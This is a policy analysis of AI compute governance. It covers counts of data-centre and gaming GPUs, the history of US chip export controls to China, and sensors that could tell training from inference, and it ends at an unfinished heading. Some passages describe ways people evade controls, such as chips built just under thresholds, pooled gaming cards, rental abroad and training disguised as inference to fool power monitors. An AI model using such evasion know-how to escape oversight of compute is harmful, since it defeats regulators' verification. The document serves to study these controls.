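| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Main uncertainty |
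|---|---|---|
| The 86 large data centres that Epoch AI tracks | about 18 million | their share of the world total |
| All other data-centre AI chips | about 22 million | how many are in small clusters |
| Nvidia chips older than the H100 (included in the rows above) | up to 1.5 million | how many still work |
| All gaming cards with circuits for AI | 6 to 33 million | the speed of the average card |
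| Gaming cards with at least 24 GB of memory | 0.7 to 2 million | assumes one card in 20 |
| Desktop computers with large shared memory | 0.13 million for each million sold | the number sold |

### Counting data-centre chips

The best public source is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Most chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so using 16-bit speeds instead would rarely change the result.

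According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Between 12 and 16 million of those were running, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. The stock has roughly doubled since then, and there are several ways to estimate it:

- Sales came to about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that quarterly sales grow about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.26-fold a quarter. The next three quarters would then add 5.0, 6.3 and 7.9 million, for a total of 39 million by the end of September 2026.
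- Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Cumulative sales were about 16 million in the third quarter of 2025, which gives 42 million a year later.
- Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that more than 60 large sites had 12 million H100-equivalents in July, about 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies 44 million, but the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

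The estimates all rest on Epoch AI's data, so their close agreement isn't independent confirmation. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for individual chips run from about two-thirds of the central figure to 1.5 times it. Applied to the whole stock, that would give a range of 27 to 60 million, though errors for different chips should partly cancel. The count leaves out chips from smaller designers and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired.

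### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracked 86 sites in September 2026, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. That is about 18 million H100-equivalents, or an average of 200,000 per site. Epoch AI also found that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was around 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Much of the other 56% is probably in ordinary cloud data centres that are too small for Epoch AI's list but still hold thousands of chips. Ownership is a better guide to how many companies a regulator would have to deal with. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter.

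About 10% of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. SpaceX's xAI had about 3% in its two Memphis data centres. Subtracting the five big owners, China and xAI leaves about 16% of the total, or 6 million H100-equivalents today. This includes other cloud companies such as CoreWeave, along with universities, governments and ordinary businesses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a "significant minority" of the world's compute to owners that couldn't be placed in any of its main groups.

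Small clusters must make up only part of that 6 million, but even 1 per cent of the world's stock is 400,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 25,000 clusters at MIRI's limit of 16.

AI hardware has become more concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study of large AI clusters, found that the share held by governments and universities had shrunk as companies built bigger machines. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that a census of data-centre chips could therefore reach very high coverage fairly easily. Export controls already require many of the big owners to keep records of their chips.

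Aarne and Petrie doubt that a census could be complete, because a government could hide a data centre and pressure companies to falsify their records. They expect inspectors to reduce the uncounted hardware to an amount comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. But consumer chips may amount to millions of H100-equivalents, so the uncounted amount could still be large.

### What AI companies use their chips for

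Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The central estimates are 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for xAI. The total is 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of the chips then running. The rest had other uses, such as selecting posts and advertisements to show people, rental to cloud customers, and running models from smaller developers.

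In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference and half for research and development (R&D). R&D had a larger share in 2024, and most of that went to experiments and other research rather than the final training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs. If it held at OpenAI in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of the company's compute.

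Epoch AI estimates that counting the chips Microsoft and others use to sell access to OpenAI's models would add about 25% to OpenAI's total. All of that is inference, so inference's share would rise from 50% to 60% (0.75 ÷ 1.25).

A limit on large training runs would therefore apply directly to a minority of the compute at OpenAI, the company with the best public figures. It could also free up compute for inference. OpenAI used about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and development at the end of 2025, and the same chips could run finished models if the law stopped it from training new ones. At the earlier estimate of 30 small agents per H100, that is enough for 26 million agents, although they would be running in data centres that a regulator knows about.

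### Converting other hardware

Using the makers' specifications, the next table applies to other hardware the rating formula in MIRI's draft, which multiplies speed by bits per number. DGX Spark is Nvidia's small desktop computer, whose processor and graphics chip share one large memory.

| Device | Memory | H100-equivalents each | Number that make one H100-equivalent | Number allowed under MIRI's limit of 16 | Their total memory |
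|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 1 | 1 | 16 | 1.3 TB |
| A100 (2020) | 80 GB | 0.32 | 3.2 | 50 | 4.0 TB |
| V100 (2017) | 32 GB | 0.13 | 7.9 | 126 | 4.0 TB |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 0.42 | 2.4 | 37 | 1.2 TB |
| RTX 3090 gaming card | 24 GB | 0.14 | 7 | about 110 | 2.7 TB |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | 0.13 | 7.9 | 126 | 16 TB |

Some of these conversions depend on the formula. Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed, without doubling it, for chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, so a V100 would count as only about 0.06 of an H100. The RTX 5090 reaches its full rating only in less precise modes. At the 16-bit speed used earlier for reading documents, 4.7 of these cards match one H100.

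The last column matters more for agents, which are limited mainly by memory. Fifty A100s have three times the memory of 16 H100s and almost twice the total bandwidth. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.4 years, while memory size and bandwidth have taken about 3.3 years to double. Older chips therefore have more memory per unit of speed, so a limit set in FLOP/s allows their owners more memory.

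The effect is largest for the desktop computers. The 126 DGX Sparks could hold nine copies of Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model, with each copy spread over 14 machines. They would run it slowly because each machine reads its memory at less than a tenth of an H100's speed.

### Consumer GPUs

Nvidia said in early 2024 that more than 100 million PCs and workstations had one of its RTX cards, which have special circuits for AI arithmetic. MIRI estimates that an H100 is 3 to 10 times as fast as most consumer PC hardware, so 100 million such cards would equal 10 to 33 million H100s. That seems high, because the RTX 4060, a popular mid-range card, is equivalent to only about 0.06 H100s, and 100 million of those would equal 6 million H100s. Expensive cards are much less common, so the total is probably nearer the lower end of these estimates.

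Most of these cards have too little memory to run the 4-bit models in the earlier comparison, which need about 18 GB before any context. The RTX 4060 has 8 GB. If one card in 20 has at least 24 GB, 5 million cards are usable. They would equal 0.7 million H100s if all were RTX 3090s, or 2.1 million if all were RTX 5090s. The one-in-20 share is an assumption, and doubling it would double these totals. More cards would also be usable with smaller models.

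Five million cards would support 10 to 30 million agents, at two to six per card. That is a small fraction of what data centres could run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they used cheap models.

Gaming cards are also harder to combine than data-centre chips. An RTX 5090 exchanges data with other cards through the PC's ordinary expansion slot, at about a seventh the speed of the direct links between H100s. This is a serious obstacle to training a large model, because the chips normally have to keep exchanging updates to all of its parameters. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that desktop cards also use a cheaper and slower type of memory.

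Running a model takes much less communication. If each card holds a few of the model's layers, it passes only a few thousand numbers to the next card for each token. Sixteen RTX 5090s have 512 GB of memory, enough for GLM-5.2 at 4 bits and some context. They would cost about $40,000 at the earlier price and count as 6.8 H100-equivalents, well below MIRI's limit.

### The case for exempting gaming cards

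Aarne and Petrie accept that leading gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than leading data-centre chips, and may even be better value. They still think a regime could probably exempt gaming cards, provided it makes some effort to stop people from gathering them into clusters.

Aarne and Petrie's argument is mostly about large organisations. Intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would probably notice a government or major company using consumer chips on a large scale, and regulators could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary buyers. Big companies already avoid gaming cards for legal and practical reasons. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that enough cards exist for a stockpile that would matter, and point out that a buyer who tried to acquire a large share of them would be conspicuous. They cite another work for this rather than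 giving their own count.

This argument is convincing for frontier training. A company that wanted the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would need about 240,000 RTX 5090s, plus buildings and power for them. But the argument assumes that the cards must be in one place, and Kryś and colleagues (2025) argue that training spread over many sites makes it less safe to assume that small clusters are harmless.

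The argument works less well for agents. Running 1,000 small agents would take about 170 RTX 5090s, costing $425,000. If there are 5 million suitable cards, that is 0.003% of them, far too few to stand out in sales data. Under MIRI's rules, 170 cards used together would be a covered cluster, but someone would have to find them first. If 170 people each ran six agents at home for their own purposes, there would be no stockpile to detect.

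Aarne and Petrie expect malicious actors to keep getting enough consumer hardware for inference and fine-tuning, but think these actors are unlikely to have the weights of powerful models if the guarantee processors protect legitimate development. Open-weight models undermine this assumption, because anyone can download their weights, and the best ones that fit on a gaming card are less than a year behind the frontier on general benchmarks. The assumption holds better for the strongest closed models, as long as their owners keep them secure.

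Aarne and Petrie's last argument applies whoever has the weights. If small amounts of compute turned out to be a serious threat, governments could require controls on new gaming cards, but recalling existing ones would probably be impractical. Malicious users could keep using old cards, so they conclude that restrictions on new ones would not be worth the burden on trade and ordinary users. Governments would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies, helped by AI.

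They do suggest a cheaper measure, a small tax on consumer chips that can run any software or have fast networking. Most people might then buy something closer to a games console, which makes it hard to run unapproved programs. The tax would affect future stocks of chips more than present ones, and it would hinder clusters more than an agent that needs only one card.

The case for an exemption therefore remains fairly strong, but mainly because the alternatives are impractical. Gaming cards could still do harm, which gives governments a reason to control dangerous models before their weights are public.

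### How long old chips last

Epoch AI found that Nvidia's H100 generation made up 77% of the total computing power of the company's AI chips before the next generation arrived in large numbers. The other 23% was older hardware, mainly A100s and V100s. The stock of all AI chips was about 6.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so older Nvidia chips made up roughly 1.5 million of those at most. That equals almost 5 million A100s, but less than 4% of today's stock.

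It isn't clear how many of these chips still work. Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts, but a chip can keep running after that. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded about 220 interruptions from faulty chips or chip memory in 54 days. If every interruption had permanently disabled a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed per year, and at that rate 62% would still work after five years. The true loss was probably lower, because some faults can be repaired, but chips may also fail more often as they age.

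Running costs could push owners to retire chips sooner. The next table assumes that each chip draws its maximum power and that electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. It doubles the chip's power draw to account for the rest of the data centre, which is the ratio Epoch AI gives.

| Chip | Electricity per hour | Per H100-equivalent of speed | Per TB/s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 28 cents | 28 cents | 8 cents |
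| A100 | 16 cents | 51 cents | 8 cents |
| V100 | 12 cents | 95 cents | 13 cents |

Old chips are more competitive for inference than their speed suggests. For work limited by arithmetic, such as training or reading long documents, an A100 uses almost twice as much electricity as an H100 for the same result. Generating tokens depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and for that work the two cost about the same to run. A V100 costs only about 60% more.

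Demand also gives owners a reason to keep their chips. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing around tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold, though the demand figure is very uncertain.

A data centre with limited electricity may replace its old chips because newer ones do more computation with the same power. If it sells the old chips, they could move from a large company that regulators monitor to a small, unmonitored owner. Aarne and Petrie would include existing chips in a register, with random inspections to check that the registered owner still has them. They would set the threshold for registration fairly low, since keeping the records costs little and would make it easier to add stricter rules later.

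### Whether uncovered hardware fades in importance

One argument for covering only new or large hardware, that everything else will soon stop mattering, is correct in relative terms. Nvidia's older generations have tended to fall below half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction, according to Epoch AI, because sales grow so fast.

But better algorithms let the same chips do more each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithmic improvements alone cut the hardware needed for a given benchmark score about threefold a year. The table shows an uncovered stock of 1 million H100-equivalents that loses 9% of its chips annually, while the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year.

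| Years from now | Working H100-equivalents | Share of the world's stock | Agents of a fixed ability it can run, compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 2.5% | 1× |
| 1 | 910,000 | 0.9% | 2.7× |
| 2 | 830,000 | 0.3% | 7.5× |
| 3 | 750,000 | 0.1% | 20× |

After three years, the stock is a much smaller part of the world's total, but it can run 20 times as many agents of today's ability. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, two-thirds of the chips would have to disappear annually to keep the number of agents constant. The threefold figure is least certain for agents, but even if algorithms improved by only 30% a year, 23% of the chips would have to disappear annually to offset the improvement.

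Newer data-centre hardware also has advantages that raw speed doesn't capture. Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as much as its 8-bit computing speed. Measured by capacity to run agents, the uncovered share would shrink even faster than the table shows, but the uncovered machines would be just as useful to their owners.

Aarne and Petrie consider the relative decline sufficient. Like Pilz, Heim and Brown, they expect the owners with the most compute to stay ahead and build defences, so they think an agreement needs to govern the moving frontier rather than a fixed level of ability. This reasoning doesn't help a regime like MIRI's, which tries to keep everyone below a fixed level. Such a regime would need its research ban to slow algorithmic progress, and it would also have to address consumer hardware, because people replace gaming cards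 as they wear out.

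## What happened when chip export controls met inference?

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. The first limits covered arithmetic speed and the links between chips, and the revised limits in 2023 still did not cover memory. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but generates text about 20% faster. The government later blocked the H20, allowed it again, approved a much faster chip and, in November 2026, extended the controls to rented computing power.

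### Limits on speed and on links between chips

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department announced controls meant to keep advanced computing out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials would normally refuse a licence for the covered chips. A chip fell under the rule only if it reached two limits together:

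- 4,800 for its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number
- 600 GB per second for the data it could exchange with other chips

The A100 scored 4,992 on the first measure (312 × 16), and its links ran at exactly 600 GB/s. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) shows that the second limit excluded a chip's connections to its memory.

Together, the limits restrained large training runs, which need fast links between chips. They did little to restrain inference because the rule did not limit how fast a chip could read its own memory.

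Nvidia only had to get below one of the limits. Within about a month it offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s, and it later slowed the H100's links to make the H800. The H800 was on the market for almost seven months before the government blocked it, according to *The H20 Problem*, a spring 2025 report by the think tank Institute for Progress. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software designed to reduce the data the chips had to exchange.

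### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, on 25 October 2023. The rule replaced the limit on links between chips with two other measures.

Total processing performance (TPP) is the same product of speed and bits as before. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its links were. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. A limit on TPP restrains work that depends on arithmetic, such as training and reading long documents.

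Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a limit on density, a manufacturer could have sold many small, efficient chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, for the customer to combine. Data-centre chips with a high density therefore needed a licence, or at least advance notice to the government, if their TPP was 1,600 or more. Both limits apply to a chip's arithmetic speed, but generating text depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which neither measure includes.

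The rule exempted chips for other markets, such as gaming cards, as long as their TPP stayed below 4,800. Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, scored about 5,300. Nvidia then made a Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, with about 10% fewer cores and a TPP of about 4,700. Both cards have 24 GB of memory and read it at about 1,000 GB/s, so the legal card could generate text about as fast as the banned one.

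### How the H20 compares with the H100

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 limits. It has a TPP of about 2,370 and a performance density of 2.9, just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2 at which it would have needed a licence or notice. The table uses Nvidia's specifications and also includes the H200, which became important later.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 148 | 989 |
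| TPP | 15,800 | 2,370 | 15,800 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Links to other chips (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The H20 also got its full-speed links back, since the new rule no longer limited them.

For the 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, an H20 is much slower than an H100 at training but can be faster at inference. Training the model would take one H100 about 92 years at full speed and one H20 about 617 years. At 16 bits per parameter (64 GB in total), memory bandwidth limits the model's output to 52 tokens per second on an H100 and 62 on an H20, which is the 20% advantage the Institute for Progress describes.

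An agent may not gain anything from the H20's faster writing, because it also has to read. In the million-token task, reading 900,000 tokens takes about a minute on the H100 and about six and a half minutes on the H20. Writing the other 100,000 takes about 32 minutes on the H100 and 27 on the H20, so the whole task takes about 33 minutes on either chip.

The comparison changes again when one chip serves many users. Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at around 37 simultaneous agents on an H20 and around 300 on an H100. But after loading this model, the H20 has 32 GB left for the agents' context, twice as much as the H100, and long contexts often fill the memory before arithmetic becomes the limit.

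The totals depended heavily on the measure used. According to the Institute for Progress, China had roughly 1 million H20s in early 2025, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million more for $16 billion. Those 2.3 million chips would have equalled about 340,000 H100s in arithmetic speed but 2.7 million in memory bandwidth.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a use the rules already restricted. The Institute for Progress had calculated that buyers would have to spread their order over almost 500 data centres to comply with that restriction, with fewer than about 2,700 H20s in each.

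Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that three months after the block, the administration assured Nvidia it could resume sales. President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

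The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic speed but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, so approving it for sale to China helped training much more than text generation. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the approval cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Those ratios match the TPP of Nvidia's B300 divided by the H20's and the H200's, respectively. The B300's lead in memory bandwidth over the best chip China could buy fell only from 2-fold to about 1.7-fold.

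The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States, an independent laboratory must test each shipment, and applicants must list any remote users from China and seven other places. The revision makes memory bandwidth a formal criterion, but every chip in the table falls below the bandwidth limit.

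Kessler told Congress in July that exports of the H200 had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also requires import licences, and it approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company reportedly had US permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

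Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 generation in its third quarter, about 15% of the value of the H20 orders from early 2025. It has now stopped shipping them, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) adds that Beijing had already refused most H200 deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says this is because Beijing wants to build demand for Chinese chips.

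### Rented chips and location checks

Until November, Chinese companies could still rent large numbers of American chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on the 19th and covers computing power for "training or running" advanced models. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Because buyers might pass chips on, the rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to American companies there.

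A significant amount means a combined TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, or 47 times MIRI's threshold for a covered cluster. At half speed, these chips would take about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI would ban training, and more than eight years to reach 10^26. They could also run about 23,000 small agents, at the earlier estimate of 30 per chip.

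Data centres that share work over a network count together towards the limit. An operator could try to stay below it by running separate sites, which is much easier for inference than for training. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may shift to training at home and running their models overseas. The relative ease of splitting up inference may be one reason for that view.

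The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts and products that people see online. An operator that relies on this exemption has to know who its customers are and what they are running. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, so it is too early to judge how well the rule works.

The Institute for Progress also wanted chips to report their location. A trusted server would send a signed message to a chip and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be, which is enough to show roughly which country it is in. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made such checks a condition of one type of authorisation, but the government never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally withdrew it. The new controls rely mainly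 on data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers.

### What Chinese developers achieved and what held them back

In November 2024 Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model trained on H20s. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) found further evidence of this in the published code, which used features that only data-centre chips support. Tencent made up for the slower chips with a mixture-of-experts design, 16-bit arithmetic and software that split the model across many chips. The H20's large memory also helped.

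Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion parameters for each of its 7 trillion training tokens, so training it takes about 2.2×10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 2,700 H20s, the most that the supercomputer restriction allowed, would need about four months at half their peak speed. About 400 H100s could finish in the same time. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the same schedule would need about 124,000 H20s or 18,500 H100s. The limits made training more expensive, but a company that could buy enough chips could still do it.

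More recent Chinese models are harder to interpret because their developers may have used restricted chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, though it doesn't describe the evidence. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, told the outlet that this may have happened in data centres outside China. AIAIAI.FYI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. At 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the data centre, that would be about 1.1 million H100s. Newer chips would provide more computing power for the same electricity.

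The developers have described shortages for both training and inference. DeepSeek's chief executive said that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem, and that money never had been. In its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company blamed gaps in the model's general knowledge on having used less training compute than its competitors.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models, and that it increasingly needed chips for inference. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

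Lin's comment suggests that restricting inference chips would also slow training. A company with plenty of H20s can use them to serve customers and keep its faster chips for research. Without them, it has to use some of the faster chips to serve customers.

### Whether the controls should cover inference

The Institute for Progress argued in 2025 that chip export controls should cover inference, partly because developers now use so much of it while making a model. It proposed restricting any data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory, which already needed a licence when sold separately. Another option it proposed was a limit on memory bandwidth, which would be easier to update.

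Either approach would have covered the H20, but buyers could combine several chips to get around a limit on each chip's bandwidth, just as they could with a limit on its speed. Together, four RTX 4090 Ds have 96 GB of memory and about 4,000 GB/s of bandwidth, the same as one H20. The slow links between them matter little for inference if several agents run at once. To prevent this workaround, the government would have to restrict gaming cards or apply its limits to groups of chips.

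There is also a commercial argument for not restricting inference chips, made by a reader in a comment on the newsletter ChinaTalk. If most future demand is for inference, a ban gives that market to Chinese chipmakers, who can spend the profits on developing better training chips. But this argument assumes that China will keep buying American chips when it can, so Beijing's refusal of most H200s has weakened it considerably.

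Gupta and colleagues reject the whole approach. They describe a cycle in which the government restricts one chip, companies switch to another, and better software makes the permitted hardware more useful. They also object that limits on chips ignore what people do with the resulting models. They say the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance, but it has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, which is what TPP measures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) similarly puts the H20 at about a sixth of the H200. The lower figure supports Gupta and colleagues' argument in one way, since Tencent trained a competitive model despite a much deeper cut in speed than they describe. But it also means that the same training took nearly seven times as many chips as it would have with H100s, a real burden when chips are scarce.

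Better measures can't solve the other problems. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls assume officials can check how buyers use chips after a sale, detect resale through other countries, and prevent buyers from renting restricted chips or pooling weaker ones. The controls provide no way to do any of this. The November rule makes large-scale renting illegal without a licence, but officials still have to find unlicensed renting.

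The Institute for Progress seems right that the H20 was a predictable result of export controls that ignored memory. Gupta and colleagues are more convincing about small-scale use, because limits on individual chips don't stop someone from combining a few weaker ones.

### Applying the lessons to a worldwide regime

MIRI's draft agreement rates chips by speed times bit length, as TPP does. Its limit of 16 H100-equivalents would therefore allow an undeclared cluster of about 107 H20s. Together they would have about 10 TB of memory, enough for six copies of Kimi K3, and eight times the total memory bandwidth of 16 H100s. A worldwide agreement would give chipmakers the same reason Nvidia had in China to design products just below the limit. Regulators could prevent this by also limiting a cluster's total memory or bandwidth before such chips go on sale.

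Other lessons are less certain to carry over. Chinese companies could rent or resell restricted chips because other countries still bought them freely. If the main chip-owning countries all joined an agreement and put their large clusters under inspection, there would be fewer places to do that. A worldwide regime may therefore leak less than the export controls did. But it would have to last much longer, and the American government reversed its decision on the H20 in three months.

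Export controls also have a different goal from an agreement meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of AI ability. The controls are meant to keep the United States ahead, and they leave American companies free to build faster chips and stronger models. If Chinese models trail by half a year when they would otherwise have caught up, the controls have been useful. The agreement would have failed if it only delayed models from passing the limit by six months.

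The export controls also don't test whether governments can stop people from running models that are already public. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of some model weights, but it exempted open-weight models. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removed the weights category. Chinese companies have published many of the models they trained under the controls, so people in any country can use them.

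## Can a regime monitor or limit inference?

Inspectors with physical access to a data centre can probably tell whether its chips are training a model or running one. They can also measure roughly how much inference the chips do, at least if the operator cooperates. Judging whether the inference is harmful is much harder, because that depends on the model's inputs and outputs. A cloud provider can see these, but when someone runs a model on their own machine, usually nobody else can.

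### Why slow links would allow inference but not training

Chips that train a model together normally have to combine their updates to its parameters after every step. For the 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, that means exchanging at least 64 GB per step at 16-bit precision. Training on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million takes 3.75 million steps. The exchanges would take about three days in total at 900 GB/s, the speed of an H100's direct links, and more than seven years at 1 GB/s.

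A chip that runs part of a finished model passes only about 10 kB to the next chip for each token, which takes about 10 microseconds at 1 GB/s. Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy of hardware controls describes an American proposal based on the fact that inference needs less communication between chips than training does. Chips could communicate quickly within an authorised group, but at less than 1 GB/s with any chip outside it. MIRI's draft would let its technical body set similar limits in declared data centres.

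Regulators could also restrict the direction in which data moves between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests letting data pass from chips that hold a model's early layers to chips that hold later ones, but not back. This would hinder training more than inference, because training has to send information about errors back through every layer, while inference sends almost nothing back. The restriction would probably require custom networking equipment.

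Links between chips are becoming a less reliable guide to whether the chips are training a model or running inference. In reinforcement learning, most of the chips may be producing practice attempts, which is ordinary inference, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that the method needs fewer parameter updates between devices. Newer pre-training methods also exchange updates less often. Ansari reports that start-ups have used them to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, over ordinary internet connections.

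Inference on a model as large as Kimi K3 also needs fast links, because its chips exchange results at every layer. Scher and Thiergart therefore doubt that training can be distinguished from inference by the traffic within a server. Slow links between servers would still obstruct conventional training of a large model, but Scher and colleagues make this claim only for the algorithms of 2025.

### What a power sensor can detect

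Each training step ends by updating the model's parameters, which inference does not do. The speed of this update is limited mostly by memory bandwidth, so the chip does less arithmetic and its power draw briefly dips.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of one H200 chip. They recorded five-second samples while the chip ran 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The software still detected at least 99% of the training in three cases and 48% to 88% in the fourth. Adding a rule to detect a dip in the signal raised detection in the fourth case to at least 98%.

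Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' own readings instead. This method needs no extra equipment, and their software reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. But the operator's software supplies the readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp argue that regulators can't rely on them alone. An external sensor avoids this problem but requires access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site.

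*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested software that compares the current a GPU draws with recordings of permitted work and flags anything that doesn't match. On one H200 GPU, the software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

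That rate is low for one chip, but it would mean about 44 false alarms a day in a cluster of 16 chips and more than 11,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating. The test model also had only 168 million parameters. The method works only if the original recording includes all the permitted work and no training.

Building-wide sensors might help monitor the largest sites. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data centre's power demand and finds that it has a regular rhythm during training, because the chips repeat the same step, but not during text generation.

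A sensor identifies the type of work a chip is doing but not its purpose. If the chip is producing practice attempts for reinforcement learning, the sensor will correctly detect inference, even though the results will help train the next model. To distinguish this from other inference, inspectors would need to know where the output goes.

### Measuring and capping the amount

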